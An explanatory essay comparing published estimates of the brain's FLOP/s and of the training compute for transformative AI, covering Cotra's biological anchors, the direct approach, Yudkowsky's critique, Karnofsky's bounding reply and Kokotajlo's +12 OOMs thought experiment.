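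Carlsmith discusses communication only briefly and hasn't checked the estimates based on it. The main figures come from AI Impacts' 2015 page *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. AI Impacts estimates the brain's performance at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. The eight supercomputers it examined performed roughly 500 to 1,000 FLOP/s per TEPS, typically 500 to 600. A brain with the typical ratio would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

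This range is the narrowest, at about one and a half orders of magnitude, but that is because AI Impacts treated the ratio as exact. It had not investigated whether brains and supercomputers have similar ratios.

### Matching the brain or copying it

Several earlier authors had other goals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published estimates of the compute needed to match the brain's functions and a separate upper bound for simulating a person's personality. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means reproducing the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs, lists the compute needed at different levels of detail. The AI researcher Eric Drexler compared brain functions with existing AI systems.

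| Author | Date | Operations per second | Method or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 1e14 | Scaling up from the retina |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2e16 | Connections × calculations per second |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 1e14 to 1e15 | Scaling up from brain regions |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 1e19 | Upper bound for simulating a personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 1e18 | Emulating a network of spiking neurons |
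| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 1e22 | Emulating the electrical activity within cells |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 1e25 | Emulating the chemistry of metabolism |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 1e43 | Emulating single molecules |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | 1e16 to 3e17 | Communication |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | 1e12 to 1e28 | Collection of other authors' estimates |
| Drexler | 2019 | Less than 1e15 | Comparison with AI systems |
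| Carlsmith | 2020 | 1e13 to 1e17 | Mechanistic method |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures alone run from 1e15 FLOP/s, for a coarse network model, to 1e43. They span 28 orders of magnitude because they are for simulating the brain at different levels of detail, so they could all be right. Tracking every molecule in a brain might take 1e43 FLOP/s even if 1e15 is enough to do everything the brain can do.

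The same gap exists for computers. Programmers once simulated every transistor in the 6502, a microprocessor that ran at about a million clock cycles per second. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only a thousand. Each simulated cycle took about a million cycles of the newer computer, although a program that did the same calculations directly would have needed very few.

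For AI forecasts, the relevant target is matching what the brain can do. Estimates for that target run from about 1e12 to 1e21, a range of nine orders of magnitude. Including estimates for emulating the brain widens the range to 31 orders of magnitude. The disagreement that remains without them is largely about facts. Three of the estimates near 1e21 are based on computation by proteins, by microtubules (tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape) and by dendrites, respectively. These processes may not matter for thinking, but the three estimates are of roughly the same quantity as Carlsmith's.

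In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants appeared to agree only that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Even the lower figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although both are for spiking neurons. A likely reason is that Sandberg and Bostrom counted operations at every time step, while Carlsmith counted them per spike, which is a difference in modelling rather than biology.

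Carlsmith also distinguishes the smallest system that could match the brain from the smallest one that people could find by training. The second may need considerably more FLOP/s, and it is more relevant to forecasting AI.

### Brain simulation since 2020

Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated *C. elegans* that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, although a map of its neural connections had existed since 1986. Since then, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a LessWrong post, models based on the worm's connections have reproduced specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain have reproduced known patterns of activity. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain on large clusters of graphics chips.

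The human-scale simulations simplify the biology, so they show how much compute a simple model needs but not whether it could do what a brain does. That question is the main source of uncertainty about the FLOP per spike, and these results haven't reduced it. A simple model that reproduced all the behaviour of a real worm or fly would be much stronger evidence for the lower figures.

According to the post, memory and the bandwidth between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. Years earlier, Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses in his simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Even a precise FLOP/s figure would therefore leave out the main hardware limits on current simulations.

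### Do the estimates agree because they share inputs?

Many of the task-matching estimates fall between 1e13 and 1e17, but they were not made independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Bostrom's 1998 estimate multiplied 1e11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, for a total of about 1e17. Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2e16. Using Carlsmith's firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second in both calculations would lower the results by two to three orders of magnitude. They would still be about as close to each other, so their closeness is not evidence that the original firing rates were right.

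The communication estimate is less independent than it looks. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the group calls communication a "relatively independent complement" to estimates based on computation. But its range for the brain is exactly what its own figures for synapses and firing rates imply:

(1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 per second.

This is the first half of Carlsmith's formula, and he took his firing rate partly from AI Impacts. Only the conversion ratio is new. It comes from the design of supercomputers and amounts to 500 to 600 FLOP per spike, instead of 1 to 100.

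Relying on similar synapse counts probably doesn't make the estimates wrong by a very large factor. Most published counts fall within a single order of magnitude, so if everyone had chosen the wrong end, the estimates would be off by about a factor of ten. Neuroscientists have made errors of that size before. They long accepted that the brain has ten glial cells (its main non-neuronal cells) for every neuron, until better counts showed a ratio of about one to one. The FLOP per spike is a more serious shared assumption, because nobody can count it under a microscope. Carlsmith has the impression that experts tend to favour either simple or complex models across the board, so their agreement on several parts of the estimate may reflect one general attitude.

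Methods that need no synapse count provide a better test. Moravec's calculation from robot vision and Drexler's comparison with AI systems both put the brain at 1e15 or below, which supports the lower half of Carlsmith's range. Moravec started from the retina, but scaling up networks that reproduce the retina's spikes by mass, volume, energy use or number of neurons gives 1e16 to 1e19 for the brain. The amount of independent support for the range therefore depends on whether a computer must reproduce those spikes or only detect the edges and movements that Moravec had in mind.

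## How far apart are the estimates of the compute needed to train such a system?

Cotra spread 90% of her probability for the training requirement over six hypotheses, with medians from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. These medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's range for the brain spans only four. Much of the extra width comes from the horizon length. In 2023, two researchers at Epoch AI criticised the breadth of her distribution and proposed another method, but their published inputs imply a range at least as wide.

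### The formula

Four of the six hypotheses use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the system performs per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A person reads three or four words a second. If a language model reads a thousand times faster and uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s, it performs as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does. Cotra centres F on 1e16, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for the neural networks of 2020 needing more compute than the brain to do the same work.

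In *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander relayed an objection to this adjustment from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had compared human technology with nature using examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given similar results twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

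P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which are roughly comparable to the brain's synapses. Cotra derives P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a system working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. An F of 1e16 therefore implies 1e13 to 1e17 parameters, and she centres her estimate on 3e14.

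The system needs K·P^α data points in training, where P is its number of parameters. Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in one example, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

That example concerns a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumes that each attempt takes an hour and that the model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second:

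1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP.

At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, training would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

For a transformative system, the same values of K and α give about 6.5e30 FLOP per second of horizon length. Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten uses a simpler version, 1e30 × H, which is closer to Cotra's medians. Her medians are probably lower than the 6.5e30 figure implies because she used probability distributions for K and α instead of these fixed values.

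### From one second to 32 years

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She finds everything from one second to several years plausible.

Some useful work has a short horizon. A model that answers customer service calls mostly needs to learn to write sensible English, and it can get feedback on that after almost every word. Even a whole call lasts only a few minutes.

The case for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years. Cotra expects that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubts that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning. Evolution produced this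 ability in animals by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years, and telling which of two models learns better might take about as long.

But there may be ways around this. People can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the final result, and a long decision can be broken into short pieces of reasoning. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

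If training mixes tasks of different lengths, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, one second. The same fraction of the remaining data has the next shortest, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so a fourfold change in q, which is a guess, changes the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

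Cotra divides the possible horizons into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude. The short band runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium band from 1,000 to 1e6 seconds (about 12 days), and the long band from 1e6 to 1e9 seconds (32 years). Her report gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long band, but this looks like a misprint, since the band's stated median and width both fit a start of 1e6 seconds, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's summary.

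### The hypotheses and their weights

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human upbringing | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Formula, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Formula, H from 1,000 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
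| Long-horizon network | Formula, H from 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The genome hypothesis assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years but only 7.5e8 parameters, because the human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. On this hypothesis, evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubts that they could do so quickly. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If the size of the genome determined the compute needed for learning to learn, training the video-game model would have cost less than $3 million. Various attempts to do this had failed, which she counts as substantial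 evidence against the hypothesis.

Her weights are judgements. She puts 80% probability on the long-horizon hypothesis, or one that requires less compute, being enough, but thinks someone could reasonably say only a third. That change alone would move the median of the whole distribution from about 1e35 to above 1e38 FLOP.

### The two outer anchors

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is anchored to 1e24 FLOP, the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s over 1e9 seconds. She sets the median about three orders of magnitude higher, at 1e27 FLOP, a shift she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason for it is that AI systems already needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language or physics that a model would have to learn. Finally,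 a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser on her report, found that human-made objects tended to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The median rises to 1e28 FLOP when Cotra reduces the probability of amounts that developers could already afford.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates how much computation all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment performed. She takes a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. At about 1e4 FLOP/s per worm and a population of 1e21, the total is 1e25 FLOP/s. Today's human population performs nearly as much, about 7e24 FLOP/s, but it was vastly smaller for most of human history. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds, so

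1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten gives 1e45 for this anchor, but Cotra's report has 1e41.

Cotra centres the evolution hypothesis on its anchor. She thinks researchers could improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations, but she may have left out some of the computation, such as simulating the DNA of the earliest animals. She treats these considerations as roughly cancelling out, which she describes as a fudge. She assumes an uncertainty of about five orders of magnitude around both anchors, skewed upwards for the lifetime anchor and downwards for the evolution anchor.

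### How four orders become sixteen

Suppose F is uncertain over the same four orders of magnitude as Carlsmith's range for the brain. The number of parameters rises in proportion to F, and the amount of data rises with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. Training compute is therefore proportional to F × F^0.8 = F^1.8, so four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in F become 7.2 in training compute. Cotra rounds this up, saying that each order of magnitude in F becomes about two in training compute.

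The horizon length adds eight orders of magnitude to the range if it can be anything from one second to about three years, and nine if it can be as long as 32 years. With the 32-year maximum, the lowest and highest possible compute requirements are 16.2 orders of magnitude apart.

As with any product of independent uncertain factors, the full width overstates the uncertainty. When independent errors multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviations combine in quadrature:

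σ(total) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where each σ is in orders of magnitude. For a log-uniform range w orders wide, σ is w/√12. This gives the following figures:

| Source of uncertainty | Full width (orders) | Standard deviation | Width of middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second, counted twice | 7.2 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Horizon length | 9.0 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Both | 16.2 | 3.3 | 9.0 |

Errors can be combined in quadrature only if they are independent. A mistake about F shifts both the compute needed per second and the amount of data in the same direction, so the widths F contributes to each add in full, giving 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent would give only √(4² + 3.2²) = 5.1.

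Uncertainty about the horizon length contributes the most to the total spread. If neuroscientists established the brain's FLOP/s exactly, and this settled F, the middle 80% would shrink only from 9.0 to 7.2 orders of magnitude. Knowing the horizon length exactly would shrink it to 5.8. Disagreement about the brain's FLOP/s therefore matters less for training compute than for running compute.

Cotra's inputs are more uncertain than those in the example. She allows about three orders of magnitude in either direction for how a transformative model might compare with the brain, and she is unsure about K and α. An error in α matters more the further a model is from the ones researchers have measured. GPT-3 has about 1e11 parameters, so reaching 3e14 means extrapolating by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, over which an error of 0.1 in α changes the data requirement by a factor of about 2. The genome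 hypothesis largely avoids this problem because its parameter count is close to that of existing models. Its parameter count also doesn't depend on F, so errors in F enter only once, which makes its distribution narrower.

### What mixing the hypotheses adds

A weighted mixture is wider than a typical hypothesis within it because the hypotheses have different centres. Its variance is the average variance within the hypotheses plus the variance between their centres. With Cotra's medians and weights, leaving out the final 10%, the standard deviation between the centres is about 3.5 orders of magnitude. If each hypothesis had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 3 orders, the mixture's standard deviation would be √(3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.6 orders. The middle 80% of the mixture would then span about 12 orders, from roughly 1e29 to 4e40 FLOP, compared with 7.7 orders for a single hypothesis.

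Even that range is too narrow, because Cotra assigns the final 10% of her probability to requirements above the evolution hypothesis and doesn't estimate how far above it they might lie. The 90th percentile of her full distribution is therefore at the very top of the range her hypotheses cover, and an 80% interval has no well-defined upper end.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel, which is true of their effect on the median but not on the width of the range. In the simplified mixture above, the median is 1e35 FLOP if the final 10% is counted as lying above everything else, compared with 3e34 for the medium-horizon hypothesis alone. Keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis narrows the range by at least four orders of magnitude, which is justified only if there is good reason to reject the others.

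### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) object that Cotra's distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude and has many free variables. They also object that models like hers don't predict intermediate milestones, so researchers can't test them against existing systems. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, does not draw on biology.

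One approach assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The reverse isn't true, since a program can play excellent Go in a recognisably inhuman style. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match their competence. The bound is only approximate, because several of its inputs are uncertain.

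To estimate it, Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law published by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss L measures how badly it does so on average. The law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

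The difference L − E indicates how easy it is to tell the model's text from human text. It is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows both probability distributions. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and reads until 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. On average this takes about

0.8 × ln(9) / (L − E) ≈ 1.76 / (L − E) tokens.

The factor of 0.8 is the judge's 90% rate of right verdicts minus the 10% rate of wrong ones. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the ratio is constant.

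A forecaster first chooses how many tokens a human expert must read to tell the model's text from a human's, then works out how small the reducible loss, L − E, has to be, and uses the scaling law to find the compute needed. In chess, the samples would be moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needed an average of 250 moves to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, most games would end before then, so the model would probably play at about grandmaster level.

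Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch for estimates of the two uncertain inputs:

| Input | 15th percentile | 85th percentile | Width (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much slower human judges are | 9.85 times | 289 times | 1.5 |
| Tokens before an expert can tell | 3,129 | 141,714 | 1.7 |

These ranges are narrow, but the scaling law turns them into a wide range of compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, reducing L − E by a factor of ten takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The two widths combine in quadrature to 2.2 orders, which correspond to about 14 orders of compute for the middle 70% of the distribution. The middle 80% covers about 18 orders, from roughly 1e26 to 4e43 FLOP, with a median of about 6e34. Excluding values below 1e25 FLOP, because developers had already reached that level, would still leave about 16 orders.

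So the published version of the direct approach is no narrower than Cotra's mixture. Its median is close to that of her medium-horizon hypothesis, but this is weak evidence for either. Both distributions are very wide, and hers is for the compute required, while the direct approach's is for an upper bound on it.

The range would be wider still if Barnett and Besiroglu hadn't treated the scaling law as exact. They acknowledge that its form and constants are uncertain. Chinchilla, the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, used about 6e23 FLOP, so reaching the median requires extrapolating the law by eleven orders of magnitude. If the exponent relating compute to L − E were 10% smaller beyond that point, the median would rise by more than an order of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that the statistical properties of language are the same throughout a text, which Barnett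 and Besiroglu admit isn't true.

The direct approach has the advantage that experiments could reduce much of its uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers could then compare the results with the calculated performance of an ideal judge. Even an exact result from this experiment would narrow the middle 80% only from about 18 orders of magnitude to 13, because the required number of tokens would still be uncertain. If both inputs were known to within a factor of two in either direction, the range would be about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

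Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed is already known. But choosing the number of tokens for transformative AI is harder, and it raises much the same question as Cotra's horizon length. The forecaster has to decide how long a system must perform well to count as able to do the work, whether for the length of a blog post, a scientific paper or a book.

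### Later estimates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* produces a date by combining this compute requirement with forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, all of which users can change, but its distribution for the requirement comes from the same method.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, though his own median is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He estimates a gap of four orders of magnitude in training compute between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The training requirement limits this gap, which can't be larger than the distance from existing systems to fully human-level ones. When Davidson drew values at random and excluded impossible combinations, the median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

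In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer gives a much narrower range. Using reasoning like that of the direct approach, the writer gives a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 1e40 FLOP. The central estimate spans only five orders of magnitude, but the writer doesn't say how likely the true value is to fall within it.

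| Estimate | Centre (FLOP) | Width (orders) | What the width covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | About 1e35 | About 12 | Middle 80% of the simplified mixture, without the final 10% |
| Davidson | 1e36 | As for Cotra | The same distribution |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | About 6e34 | About 18 | Middle 80%, for an upper bound |
| *A proposed method for forecasting AI* | 1e30 to 1e35 | 5 | A central estimate with no stated probability |

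Some newer forecasts use the length of tasks that AI systems can complete instead of total FLOP. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the forecasting group AI Futures guessed AI would begin seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. He compares this range, which spans about one order of magnitude, directly with Cotra's range for horizon length, which spans nine. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge an attempt during training, while the newer measure is how long a task would take a person. A system trained on short attempts might still complete long tasks, so agreement on task length wouldn't settle how much compute training requires.

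## Do the anchors constrain the true requirement at all?

A narrow range is no use if the true value lies outside it, and a gain in bits is calculated without knowing whether it does. Suppose a forecaster starts with a log-uniform belief over 40 orders of magnitude, then puts 90% of the probability on four of them. This is a gain of about 2.5 bits, measured by relative entropy. If the true requirement lies within those four orders, the probability density there has risen ninefold. If it lies elsewhere, the density there has fallen to a ninth of what it was, which makes the new forecast worse than the original.

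Compute figures for brains, upbringings and evolution are informative about AI only if they are related to the compute a machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, denies this connection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He presents his case as a dialogue between himself and imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

### Watts and operations

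Yudkowsky argues that comparing computers with the brain in FLOP is as futile a way to predict when human-level AI will arrive as comparing them in watts. Nobody expects it to arrive as soon as computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because chips and neurons plainly use energy in different ways, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. In his view, the FLOP comparison seems more sensible only because nobody knows how the brain turns operations into thought, or how the first human-level AI will.

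In his view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but they have no comparable graph for knowledge and know almost nothing about how the required computing power falls as knowledge grows. The brain provides a single data point, at zero knowledge, because it came from natural selection.

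Wide intervals and alternative calculations don't help. Yudkowsky imagines a law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone who assumes that the necessary IQ is 200 today, and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190, can calculate that the danger begins in fifteen years. But the 200 is made up, and the forecast wouldn't improve if they made it up in five different ways with a wide interval around each. Yudkowsky thinks the extra calculations do harm, because readers give more authority to a long report that considers many ways it could be wrong.

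All six of Cotra's hypotheses rely on some biological quantity. Combining them accounts for uncertainty about which quantity matters, but barely for the possibility that none does. The probability she reserved for requirements outside the six covers only higher ones, although Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind to be overestimates. When someone calculated in about 2006 that evolution had taken some 1e43 operations to produce the human brain, Yudkowsky dismissed the figure as absurdly high. He argued that only someone with no idea how to design a mind would need to re-run evolution, and that people accumulate ideas over time. By his reckoning, gradient descent (training a network in small steps that each reduce its error) had cut the compute needed by about ten orders of magnitude by 2020.

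### A bound instead of a best guess

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agrees with much of the criticism. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error that Cotra's figures assume, and he thinks computing power probably won't be the only obstacle. Climate modellers try to include every major factor that affects the temperature, whereas Cotra left out some factors that are almost certain to matter for AI, such as the difficulty of assembling training data for some tasks. Karnofsky values her figures because they indicate when computing power will be so plentiful that a lack of it could hardly be what holds AI back.

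This argument doesn't require brains and machines to work alike. If several routes lead to human-level AI, the requirement is the cost of the cheapest:

requirement = min(C₁, C₂, C₃, …) ≤ Cₖ,

where each C is the cost of a route that works and Cₖ is the cost of any one of them. A better idea can only lower the minimum. In terms of probability,

P(requirement ≤ x) ≥ P(route k works) × P(route k costs ≤ x, if it works).

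Suppose a route has an 80% chance of working and, if it works, a 90% chance of needing less than 1e38 FLOP. The true requirement then has at least a 72% chance of being below 1e38 FLOP. If the route has only a 20% chance of working, that minimum drops to 18%, however precisely we know how much compute it needs.

The main question is therefore whether the route works. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a human, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Neither opinion depends on neuroscience, since biology only suggests how large a model to plan for.

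The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance had mostly held as of early 2026. But developers have changed their methods, for example by letting models reason at length before they answer, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess exactly as he made it.

Yudkowsky also doubts, more generally, that computation can substitute for missing ideas. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, then researchers using only the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He doesn't believe this. In 2006, researchers had no standard way to get much better results from a much larger computing budget. The winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because training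 one much larger model wouldn't have worked as well. An upper bound based on 2006 methods might therefore have been meaningless, and one based on 2020 methods is safer only to the extent that those methods keep producing better results as computation increases.

If the route works, Karnofsky's reply answers the comparison with watts for an upper bound, but it does not support the centre of the range. If Cotra's figures measure the compute needed for routes that developers will probably improve on, they are too high as best guesses, by an amount nobody has estimated. Cotra recognised this, but still treated her distribution as a rough central estimate because she expected obstacles outside her model to have the opposite effect. Karnofsky's own bounds are also loose. He gives even odds of transformative AI by 2060 and says he could sympathise with anyone who put the probability between 25%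 and 75%. He would normally give 60% to 65% to something he would be mildly surprised not to see, but he lowered the figure because he thinks such a striking claim carries a burden of proof.

Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy raise an objection to his own argument. If Cotra's route works, her figure is an informative upper bound. If it doesn't, the requirement could be higher than she thinks, and he can't call her figure a predictable overestimate. He concedes that the objection has some merit and separates two claims. He says that the biological estimate, on its own terms, provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that his own model leads him to expect it sooner than Cotra does.

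### What could 1e35 FLOP buy?

Kokotajlo's thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* turns the question round by fixing the amount of computation and asking what people could build with it. In his story, a Compute Fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Over the next five years, the largest projects use 1e35 FLOP where the real ones used 1e23. He describes five things they might do:

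| Project | What its builders do | How they use the computation |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a network the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games, and on predicting text, images and video | About 1e34 FLOP for the games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a model with 1e17 parameters on text, audio and video, then organise copies into bureaucracies that split up tasks | Selecting among 50,000 bureaucracies for 50,000 generations |
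| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world | The whole budget, a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution |
| Skunkworks | Search automatically for better engineering designs | Simulations with a million times more computation |
| Neuromorph | Simulate rough copies of a scanned brain and select those that learn | Ten billion simulated years at 1e25 FLOP each |

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that transformative AI would follow. He would say 99% if he didn't allow for other people's disagreement and for possibilities he hasn't thought of. Cotra's median is near 1e35 FLOP, which implies a chance of about 50%.

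Much of this gap could come from whether the projects would fail together. Kokotajlo considers Neuromorph the least promising of the five and still gives it more than a 50% chance. If each project had a 50% chance and they were independent, all five would fail one time in 32, so the chance of at least one success would be 97%. If they all depended on the same unknown, the chance of at least one success would be only 50%. After discussing the post with others, Kokotajlo named one possible common cause of failure. Language models might stop improving with scale for some unknown reason, which would probably make both Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar fail.

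Carlsmith tried the exercise in a written exchange with Kokotajlo, for a slightly different target: AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. He gave a 35% chance to scaled-up models trained mainly on text, images and video. He gave OmegaStar a 40% chance if that failed, which adds 26 points, and everything else a 10% chance if both failed, which adds another 4. The total is 65% by 1e35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020. He gave six orders a 25% chance of being enough. If the probability is spread evenly between those two points, his median is about ten orders, or 1e33 FLOP, a hundredth of Cotra's.

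He said he was making up the numbers as he went. He also suspected that the exercise is persuasive partly because a trillion sounds impressive, and suggested trying it on earlier periods without hindsight. He worried too that the phrase "2020 methods" was unclear, since it could exclude only major new ideas or also the routine work of collecting data and making things run.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more specific objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each, with Neuromorph's amount of computation per neuron, would take only about 3e17 FLOP, or $3 of computing. If the method worked, Shah would expect somebody to have produced a convincing worm already. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons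 individually. Shah replied that even if they were 100 times harder, the computing would cost $300. Researchers lack the knowledge to simulate a worm convincingly, and a trillion times more computation might not make up for that.

Amp(GPT-7) and Skunkworks don't depend on any biological figure. Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky wrote about brains can still ask whether either would work. If one would, the compute it uses is an upper bound on the true requirement.

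### Does evolution set a ceiling?

Evolution looks like the safest upper bound, because it is the one process that has certainly produced human intelligence. In a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader objected that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that the computation one needs reveals little about what the other needs. Karnofsky replied that this difference doesn't refute the guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. He is right about the upper bound, since researchers who found nothing better could imitate evolution. But the bound has to include all the computation that imitating evolution would take.

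The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in. Cotra had assumed that simulating the environment would take little computation compared with running the model, partly because video games take about as much computation as the programs that play them. But real animals ate, chased and infected one another, and a simulation that left out too much of this might never produce intelligence.

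Kokotajlo estimated the compute needed to simulate the environment, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. Her calculation uses 1e25 FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at once, so an environment that used 4e24 FLOP/s would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, that is about 1e12 FLOP/s for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly the performance of a good graphics card. He thought this was probably enough. But divided among 1e21 worms, it is only a few thousand FLOP/s each. Allowing 1e12 FLOP/s for each worm instead would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude, to 1e48 FLOP.

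Kokotajlo doubted that the worms needed such detail. Others in the discussion noted that the squares would have to exchange information whenever something crossed a boundary, and that better machine-learning algorithms wouldn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for physics simulations. Kokotajlo accepted that the upper limit might have to rise by six orders of magnitude, but said this would barely affect his forecast because he had only used it as a loose bound.

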